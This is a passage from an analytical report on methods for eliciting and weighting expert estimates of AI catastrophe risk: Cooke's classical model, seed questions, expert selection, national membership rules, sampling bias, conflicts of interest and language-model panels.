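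Here are two invented experts after ten seeds:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | G | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hits | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert A's G is 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)], or 2.1. Expert B was severely overconfident, with 90% intervals that missed the true value six times out of ten. An expert with hits of 1, 4, 4 and 1 would have scored 0.83, higher than Expert A, because 90% intervals should sometimes miss.

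Bias lowers the score as much as overconfidence does. An expert who guessed too low on nearly every question, with hits of 0, 1, 5 and 4, would also score about 0.002.

### From scores to weights

If calibration were all that counted, experts could do well by being vague. The classical model therefore includes an information score, which measures how tightly an expert's probability is concentrated. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the truth, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's information on one seed is then

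p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

where r is the share of the range that each bin takes up. Suppose the seed is a benchmark score and the range runs from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 give an information score of 0.23, and quantiles of 35, 50 and 65 give 0.79. The expert's overall score is the average across the seeds.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The combined answer is a linear pool, which is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If Expert A has an information score of 0.23 and Expert B has 0.79, their products are about 0.125 and 0.0014, so Expert A receives 99% of the weight. If Expert A then puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% and Expert B puts it at 20%, equal weights give 11% and performance weights give 2.2%.

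Expert B's narrow intervals made almost no difference. Within a panel, calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands and information scores by a factor of a few, so information scores mainly matter when experts are about equally well calibrated.

Cooke includes the cut-off because, with it, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they believe. Robert Clemen, an early critic, objected in 2008 that the calibration score alone does not have this property, and ten seeds are too few to count as a long run. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combined answer on the seeds as if it were one more expert, and keeps the value whose combined answer scores best.

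Weighting experts by their record often leaves one or two people with nearly all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions and then estimated how likely various patients were to die within 30 days. Two surgical residents, with calibration scores of 0.53 and 0.32, together received 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the combined estimates ranged from 11.9% to 50.8% with these weights and from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights. Cooke argues that giving experts no weight does not mean rejecting them, because a smaller group already captures what they had to contribute. A government might find this argument hard to accept if all of its experts received zero weight.

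### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the two in 2008, using 45 studies from up to 2006, and performance weights did better. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* raises two objections to the comparison. Cooke and Goossens scored each combination by calibration times information, the same product that determines the weights. They also tested the combinations on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights, so the result could not show whether the weights would help on new questions.

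Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, addressed the second objection. They used 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. For each study, they calculated weights from some of the seeds and tested the weighted combination on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. With 80% of the seeds used for the weights, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no real difference, a result at least that good would have a probability of 0.001.

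The product of the two scores averaged 1.4 times the equal-weight figure on held-back seeds, compared with 3.4 times on the original seeds. The ratio on held-back seeds ranged from less than 0.5 in a study of surgery in San Diego to more than 7 in a study of errors by flight crews.

On the held-back seed questions, performance weighting was somewhat worse calibrated than equal weighting, but it scored higher overall because its distributions were about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration minor, since average scores of 0.5 and 0.6 are both respectable. That seems fair for most engineering quantities, but the trade-off is doubtful for catastrophe, because a narrower distribution could cut off the upper tail.

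Performance weighting did best where the panel included at least one well-calibrated person. The average advantage was 1.54 times when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05 and 1.14 times when it was below. A panel on AI risk with no well-calibrated member would therefore gain little from the weights. The number of experts and the number of seed questions showed no clear relation to success.

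Clemen had tried a different check in 2008, removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and testing the result on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the check to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then to 40 and found none.

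In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. He imagined two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives each side 50%. Removing one tail makes the expert who favours heads look four times as good as the other. The combination then gives tails only a 32% chance when the analyst tests it on the removed tail. Over ten tosses, this makes the combination look about a hundred times worse than it is.

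The bias is real, so Clemen's result is weak evidence against performance weights. Some of the favourable evidence also comes from researchers other than Cooke. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every split in 62 studies and found that performance weights did better in 45 of the studies. Colson and Cooke later combined the non-overlapping studies with their own and found that performance weights did better in 54 of 73. Performance weights seem to give a modest advantage on questions that resemble the seed questions.

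### How much ten seeds can show

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that ten seed questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Luck matters a great deal in such a small sample. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value 70% of the time in the long run. On ten seed questions, she has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer and a 35% chance of missing four or more. If her misses fall evenly at both ends, two misses give her a calibration score of 0.83 and four give her 0.10. Chance alone could thus change her weight by a factor of eight. In the simulations of *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), even 100 yes-or-no questions did not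 reliably separate the most accurate forecasters from the lucky ones.

The best reply to Bolger and Rowe is that the differences within real panels are usually much larger than 0.1. Cooke reports that the best calibration score in a study is generally at least 10,000 times the worst. Across 49 studies since 2006, only 140 of 530 experts scored above 0.05. Ten seed questions are enough to identify wildly overconfident experts, but too few to rank the rest reliably.

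There is a case for weighting experts by their scores without the optimised cut-off used in the standard method. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Yuri Calleo, 2026), performance weights without the cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Performance weights with the cut-off put almost all the weight on one or two people and improved little or not at all on equal weights.

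Calleo's main concern is the assumption that seeds are independent. If the seeds are the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions, a worldwide surge will push most of the true values above the experts' estimates, so a single surprise makes a perfectly calibrated expert look badly biased. In the most extreme simulation, with 100 strongly related seeds, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

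The remedy is to estimate how many independent seeds the set is equivalent to. For three published studies of political violence, conflict and oil markets, Calleo's baseline estimates suggest that 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, although the figures depend on how the analyst models the connections between seeds. Each added seed helps less, and if the underlying correlation between every pair is at least 0.25, no number of seeds can be equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones.

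The basic correction counts an expert's seeds as fewer than they are. For the biased expert with hits of 0, 1, 5 and 4, counting her ten seeds as only five lowers G from 14.7 to 7.3 and raises her calibration score from 0.002 to 0.06. Calleo found that the corrected scores were fairer to individual experts, but that the combined forecasts were similar or slightly worse.

### Choosing seeds for AI

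The answers to seed questions about AI are likely to be closely related, because the same advances raise benchmark scores, revenue and the number of people using AI. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, nearly all the true values will be higher than experts expected. Ten questions about capabilities may therefore test experts little better than one question about the pace of AI.

Benchmark scores are still the easiest seed questions to find. Organisers can ask what the next version of a model will score on a named test, and the answer may arrive within weeks. Lorenz and Fritz checked their panels of language models in a similar way, by hiding one AI agent's success rate on a set of security tasks and asking the panel to estimate it. The panels' best guesses followed the true rates closely, but their plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, which suggests the panels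 were overconfident.

There is less room for dispute over how to measure company revenue, but predicting it well may show only that an expert follows the business news. Incident counts are more directly related to harm, but they also depend on who must report an incident and to whom, so a new reporting law could double the count without any change in the danger.

Looking up the answers is a growing problem too. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts who used one to answer the seed questions at home could get the AI's score, then use their own judgment on the catastrophe questions. Organisers would need to supervise experts while they answer the seed questions, or allow the same AI help on both sets.

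Even a well-chosen seed question resolves within a year or two, while the risk estimate may cover decades. The same problem arises in forecasting artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with more weight given to the forecasters who do best, but it treats the step from those questions to long-range ones as an open problem.

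Experts' accuracy on seed questions, whose answers can be checked, is most relevant to a catastrophe risk when that risk can be broken into parts. A person who accurately predicts how often AI agents will break into test systems probably knows something about the chance that a criminal will write working malware with AI help. Nobody has found a comparable seed question for loss of control.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

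The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a rare direct test, because the same people forecast both near-term events and long-term risks. In 2022, its 169 participants, who included superforecasters and specialists, answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they scored on the first 38 questions to resolve.

The correlations between accuracy on those 38 questions and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting the participants by their record would therefore not consistently raise or lower the estimated risk.

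This was a weak test of forecasting skill. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual participants did no better than simply predicting no change. Because the test did so little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, it could have missed a real link between skill and risk estimates.

The AI questions were harder. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

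| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would justify giving the specialists far more weight. But all four outcomes reflect the same unexpectedly rapid progress, and if they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to three.

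The specialists had no such advantage elsewhere. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

The choice of seed questions could therefore shift the combined risk estimate. Specialists gave higher estimates of AI risk than superforecasters did, so weights based on the four AI outcomes would raise the combined estimate. Weights based on all 38 questions would probably leave it close to the equal-weight result. An organiser who knew this could pick seed questions that favour the answer they wanted.

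The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining many people's forecasts mattered far more there than finding the right group.

As a substitute for track records, the tournament organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people who did this well gave much lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among specialists, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

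The paper suggests that the best predictors may understand their opponents' arguments best. A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone whose own estimate is close to the typical answer will predict that answer well. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 32% will do badly on this test if most others give far lower estimates, whether or not 32% is right. The test is a poor basis for weights because it could penalise people simply for disagreeing.

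### Forecasts of AI since 2025

More recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
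| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

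Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. He had put the chance that it would solve a famous one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

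Todd chose which forecasts to include, and some of his own were informal remarks, so this exercise is less rigorous than the tournament's scoring. But the direction of the errors is hard to doubt, and it matches the tournament's results on AI. If organisers used these quantities as seeds, company leaders would probably get more weight and superforecasters less.

Weighting experts by their record could easily reward optimism about AI progress more than judgment. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well when progress is rapid and badly when it slows. To distinguish optimism from judgment, organisers would need seed questions from slow periods as well as fast ones, or about quantities that did not rise with the general trend.

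Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd reports that they were right. They had misjudged how quickly AI would improve, but were much better at judging how quickly it would change the economy. A catastrophe is also an effect on the world, so it depends on defences, institutions and human choices as well as on AI's capability. Seed questions about effects would therefore test a risk panel better than more questions about benchmarks, although they take longer to resolve.

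### Seeds from one country

Most of the easily available seed questions about AI draw on American sources. OpenAI and Anthropic publish in English, American news outlets follow their revenue, and many well-known benchmarks come from American universities and companies. The same ten questions could therefore be harder for the Chinese experts on a panel than for the American ones.

An expert who is unfamiliar with a topic can get much less weight even if she is honest about her uncertainty. A Chinese researcher who knows less about American revenue can state a wider range, and if the range is honest, she should in principle still be well calibrated, but her information score will be lower. If two experts have the same calibration score but information scores of 0.23 and 0.79, their weights are 22% and 78%.

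Real experts may face a larger penalty for unfamiliarity with a subject. In Cooke's experiment with teachers and students, people with less experience of a subject were worse calibrated on it as well as less informative, and calibration scores can fall by factors of hundreds. Calleo's simulations suggest that when seed questions share a common surprise, the standard score also penalizes calibrated experts with only general knowledge more than calibrated experts with inside information. At the strongest level of dependence in one set of simulations, 25.5% of the generalists scored below 0.05, and a corrected score reduced that to about 9%. A foreign expert who relies on public reports is in much the same position.

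Language could have a similar effect. Experts who read the questions in translation may misread the conditions, and misunderstanding one seed question out of ten can change an expert's weight considerably. Nobody appears to have measured either effect among AI experts from different countries.

Local seeds are sometimes appropriate. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator based the seeds on past changes in food prices because the panel had to estimate future ones. The WHO food study used separate regional panels for some diseases. If a panel is estimating the chance of an accident at an American laboratory, an expert who knows American laboratories deserves more weight.

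Because a global catastrophe concerns more than one country, organisers could use equal numbers of American, Chinese and international seed questions, prepare them in English and Chinese, and have bilingual specialists check that the versions match. They could then recalculate the weights, leaving out each country's questions in turn. If the American experts' combined weight fell from 80% to 30% without the American questions, the seeds would be measuring local knowledge more than skill at judging uncertainty, and equal weights would be safer.

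Balanced seed questions would not stop experts from answering strategically. An expert could answer them all honestly, earn a large weight, and then adjust her estimate of catastrophe risk to suit her government or employer. Scoring rewards honesty only on questions that somebody will check. Her answer would distort the result more if she had a larger weight, so a joint panel might also limit the weight of any one expert or country.

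## Who counts as an expert, and of which country

Before organisers can limit the weight of any one expert or country, they have to decide who is an expert and which country each expert belongs to. The criteria differ between studies of AI risk, are often covered in a sentence or two of the methods section, and can change the result a great deal.

### Criteria of expertise

Saeri and colleagues sought panellists with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" concerning harms from AI. This criterion is sensible but too loose to apply to a list of names, so organisers use something they can check instead.

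Publication is the easiest criterion to check. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. This leaves little room for favouritism, since the organisers choose venues rather than people. But a conference paper shows skill at AI research, and its author may know nothing about pathogens or power grids. Grace and colleagues also warn that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. The rule also leaves out company engineers who have stopped publishing and military researchers who were never able to publish.

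Citations give a narrower test of expertise. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–13 survey of the 100 most cited AI authors of all time. Selecting by all-time citations favours long careers. The survey also included published members of the Greek AI association and people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, most of whom did no technical work. Anyone in two groups received one questionnaire, but their answers counted in both.

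Saeri and colleagues counted people as experts if they had two years in a relevant post or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria include policy advisers and safety staff whom a conference list would miss. However, people seldom build a career around a risk they consider negligible. A machine learning professor who thinks the subject is overblown and has never written about it would meet neither criterion.

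A good forecasting record shows skill at judging uncertainty, though only over the short periods that tournaments cover. Requiring such a record excludes nearly every working scientist, because few have entered a tournament. Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists because telling 24 risks apart takes technical knowledge that general forecasters lack. They accept that their panel may be less well calibrated as a result.

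Knowledge of weapons or security matters most for estimating the risk of misuse. A virologist knows which steps in growing a pathogen beginners get wrong, but may never have used an advanced AI model. Some of the best-informed people hold security clearances and can't write down the reasons for their estimates, which is a problem for procedures that rely on written reasons.

Hardly anyone meets all four criteria, so a panel on AI catastrophe needs a mix of people, each answering the questions they know about. Saeri and colleagues took this approach in their study, but they concede that specialists may be unusually worried about their own field.

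O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They cite work in the sociology of technology predicting that those closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. If that holds for AI, a panel made up mostly of people who study AI from outside could be overconfident, whether its risk estimates are high or low.

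### Rules of national membership

A national pool needs a rule for assigning people to countries, and the obvious rules can place the same person in different countries. Two invented researchers illustrate the problem. Lin is a Chinese citizen who took her first degree in Beijing and now works in San Francisco for a Californian laboratory. Weber is a German citizen who took his first degree in Munich and works there in the research office of a Chinese company.

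| Rule | Lin | Weber |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | China | Germany |
| Place of first degree | China | Germany |
| Country of work | United States | Germany |
| Employer's home country | United States | China |
| Government nomination | Whichever government nominates her, if any | Whichever government nominates him, if any |

Citizenship determines some legal duties, such as those concerning state secrets, but Lin would change pools on the day she became an American, even if her opinions stayed the same. The place of a first degree never changes, and organisers can usually find it on a public profile. It gives some indication of where a person's ideas were formed, but not of who pays them now. Country of work reflects the laws, colleagues and news that surround a person, while the employer's home country is a better guide to loyalties and inside knowledge. Government nomination shows only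 whom a government is willing to put forward.

Published studies use different rules. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used respondents' undergraduate institution as a stand-in for country of origin. They noted that many of the Asian respondents to their 2016 survey now studied or worked outside Asia. The 2023 survey also used undergraduate institution, while O’Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to name their country of work. The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* consists of nominees. Lin would therefore be Asian in the 2016 and 2023 surveys but American in O’Donovan and colleagues' study, so "Chinese" results from studies with different rules cannot be compared.

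The right rule depends on the question. Place of first degree suits a study of how education shapes opinion, while country of work and employer suit a study of national or commercial interest. A joint exercise between rival governments is harder because both may reject someone like Lin. American officials might object to her Chinese citizenship, and Chinese officials to her job at an American laboratory. Yet she may understand both countries' AI research better than anyone else on the list.

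Organisers could record the first four facts for every panel member and report the results under each rule. A gap between countries that appeared under all four rules would be hard to dismiss as a product of the definition. However, the four facts together may be enough to identify someone in a small panel.

### Conference authors, arXiv authors and volunteers

After defining an expert, organisers still need to find people who fit the definition and get them to respond. O'Donovan and colleagues found experts through arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. They chose it partly because people in companies and the public sector use it. Saeri and colleagues recruited through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves.

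| | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | O’Donovan and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Authors at six AI venues | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020–24 | Invitations, referrals, self-nomination, outreach |
| People invited | 18,459 | 99,516 | 826, plus an unknown number |
| People who answered | 2,778 | 7,595 started, 4,260 analysed | 272, of whom 163 came from the 826 |
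| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed | 20% of the 826, unknown for the rest |

These percentages are calculated differently. The 7.6% includes everyone who began the arXiv survey, even those who didn't finish. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the conference surveys, gives a figure of 4%, which includes only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. The fairest comparison uses finished questionnaires, which came from about 14% of the conference authors and 5% of the arXiv authors. Payment explains some of this gap, since Grace and colleagues offered everyone $50 after a trial in which the paid group replied much more often, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues offered nothing.

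The 20% rate is the highest but the least informative, because it leaves out the other 109 members of the panel and because nobody knows how many people saw the public form and ignored it.

A low response rate biases a survey's average only if the people who reply hold different views from those who do not. The error equals the share who did not reply multiplied by the gap between the two groups' averages. If 15% of researchers reply and give an average of 10%, while the other 85% would have averaged 6%, the survey's average is too high by 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points. Organisers never see the non-respondents' average, so they look for indirect evidence of it.

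Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who replied to the 2023 survey and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for authors with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

Differences in opinion are harder to detect. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so worried researchers had little reason to reply more often than others. As AI Impacts also points out, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that strongly worried researchers did not produce the median, but it does not establish what the 85% who did not reply believe.

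Self-selection can have a large effect on survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band among people who chose to attend a Harvard event and answered an adapted version of the same question before it began. Slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress explain some of the tenfold difference, but probably not all of it.

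Who replies also depends on language and geography. Saeri and colleagues' panel was 79% European or North American. Of the 3,765 people who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, 25% named the United States, 11% the United Kingdom and 8% China, although China has far more AI researchers than the United Kingdom. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, to people who had published in English, so it could not reach Chinese researchers who publish only in Chinese.

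### Reweighting a lopsided sample

Organisers can partly correct a lopsided sample by counting some answers more than others. In O’Donovan and colleagues' sample, roughly 940 people worked in the United States and 300 in China. They did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, but suppose they had, and that the Americans averaged 12% and the Chinese 6%. The plain average of those 1,240 answers would be

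(940 × 12% + 300 × 6%) / 1,240 ≈ 10.5%.

To count the two countries equally, we give each a total weight of 620. Each American answer then counts 0.66 times (620/940) and each Chinese answer 2.07 times (620/300). The average becomes 9%.

The correction costs precision, because the result now leans heavily on fewer people. A standard formula divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

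1,240² / (940 × 0.66² + 300 × 2.07²) ≈ 910.

The reweighted sample is therefore about as precise as 910 equally weighted answers. Reweighting is a bigger problem for small panels. Saeri and colleagues' regional table lists 91 experts from North America and 17 from Asia. Weighting the two regions equally would give each Asian expert more than five times the influence of each North American, and the 108 answers would be about as precise as 57 equally weighted ones.

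The calculation also requires a target weight for each country, and making those weights equal is a political choice. Weighting countries by their number of AI researchers would treat individual researchers equally instead, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready list of AI researchers worldwide.

Reweighting cannot add people who were never in the sample. The 300 researchers in China had posted papers in English and answered a survey in English. Doubling their weight gives more influence to internationally connected Chinese researchers but still leaves out their colleagues who publish only in Chinese. Similarly, if no weapons scientist replied, no weighting can include weapons scientists' views.

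Weighting by country also cannot correct for a link between people's opinions and their willingness to reply. Suppose that in both countries half of all researchers would say 2% and half 18%, so the true average is 10%. If those who would say 18% are twice as likely to reply, the survey average in each country is (2 + 18 + 18)/3, or about 12.7%, and the combined average is the same however the countries are weighted.

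### Experts with a stake

Laboratory staff see new models before the public does and may know of unpublished safety test failures, so a panel without them would be working from old information. But these staff also draw salaries from the companies whose products they are judging, and many own shares. It is hard to say which way this pushes their answers, because a high estimate may invite regulation but may also advertise how powerful the product is. Organisers therefore can't simply adjust the answers up or down.

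Laboratory staff may also believe something different from what they say in public. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports his written claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, laboratory staff would give higher risk estimates anonymously than in public.

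Other insiders soon spoke up. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who leads work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. That objection is fair when a number is posted online without explaining how its author reached it. The warnings also came within days of one another, so they are not independent estimates.

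People outside the companies have stakes too. Staff at safety organisations depend on grants to study the danger they are helping to estimate. Organisers may also have a stake. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded both the 2023 survey and work on reducing AI risk. AI Impacts replies that it had little reason to please a funder because money for such surveys was easy to find. Saeri and colleagues state that Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which supported their study and reviewed its design, did not influence the results.

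O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. Applying this advice strictly would exclude most of the people who know the latest systems. One compromise is to let staff from AI companies brief the panel and answer its questions, but not give estimates. The panel then depends on what the companies choose to reveal. Organisers could instead include the staff's estimates and publish the combined figure both with and without them.

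State employees may know a great deal but not be free to say it. An official whose government insists that AI is under control takes a risk by putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%, even on an anonymous form, if only two people from that ministry are on the panel and the answer could be traced. It is also hard to decide who counts as a state employee, since many leading Chinese researchers work at state universities and some American specialists work at national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

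Survey researchers handle such cases with a technique called randomised response. Each expert privately tosses a coin before answering whether their estimate is above 10%. On heads they say yes whatever they think, and on tails they answer truthfully. If 60% of the panel says yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of the panel puts the risk above 10%. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was sincere. But the coin adds so much noise that with 20 experts, that 20% estimate would have a standard error of about 22 points. The method therefore suits a large national survey better than a panel, and it offers no protection against a government that tells its employees what to answer.

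### Language models as panel members

Organisers may be tempted to use language models, which are fast and cheap, in place of experts who are expensive, partisan or afraid to speak. Lorenz and Fritz tested this in February 2026 with panels of five copies of one model, each copy told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer.

On the malware question that split Groups A and B in Murray and colleagues' study, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 16.6 between the two human groups. A panel of Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Group A by 12.8 points, so the choice of model mattered a good deal. The models did worse on a study of melting ice sheets, where their medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human panel's.

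Assigning roles to the models added little variety to their answers. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers differed by 2.4 points between roles played by the same model and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After one round of feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. A panel of five specialists played by one model is close to one respondent answering five times, so its narrow spread is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

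For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers directly about extinction, using the 2023 survey's question word for word. He ran the study in November 2026 for about $35 in total. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

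Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates. The odds they gave were 1.25 times those from American models, so a 10% estimate from an American model corresponds to about 12% from a comparable Chinese one. The evidence for a difference is weak, since a joint test across American, Chinese and other developers did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.069). A Chinese company's model is also a poor substitute for Chinese experts. Kauk classified each model by where its developer is based and asked every question in English.

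Treating the models' agreement as 241 separate judgments would be a mistake, because developers train the models on much of the same text. That text probably includes the published results of the survey Kauk reused, and 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If researchers estimate 5% or 16%, newspapers report it, and models trained on those newspapers produce an estimate of 10%, the models have added nothing to the researchers' estimates. Kauk also considers independent judgment unlikely, and adds that developers' alignment methods may shape the answers too.

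If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 241 models are therefore equivalent to about two independent respondents if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because nobody knows the right answer, but the newer models in Kauk's sample agree more closely than the older ones. He notes that this could reflect more shared training data or better knowledge of what AI can do.

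Lorenz and Fritz's results don't support the 10% either. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 can't have copied the cybersecurity experts' estimates, which appeared after the models' training data ended, but the questions concerned cyberattacks. When the models predicted how often AI agents would succeed on security tasks, their accuracy depended on being given evidence of a kind that nobody could supply about extinction. On two of the three sets of tasks, the correlation between the predicted and true success rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero once Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests.

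Language models are more useful for preparing a human panel. They can catch ambiguous wording, as in the ransomware study, and show whether new evidence would matter. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the ice-sheet study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, a change large enough to justify asking the experts again. Organisers should also ask panel members whether they consulted a model. If most did, American and Chinese experts might converge on 10% only because they had asked the same few systems.

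## How estimates differ by profession and employer

Human experts disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe far more than the language models in Kauk's study did. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists public estimates ranging from 99.99%, by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust, by Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, but also that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

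Studies that put the same question to whole groups have found large gaps between the estimates of different professions, but hardly any between those of people at universities and people at companies. Estimates from a handful of famous people are too few to show whether profession or employer makes a difference.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. These were the median estimates for AI:

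| Outcome by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction due to AI: fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

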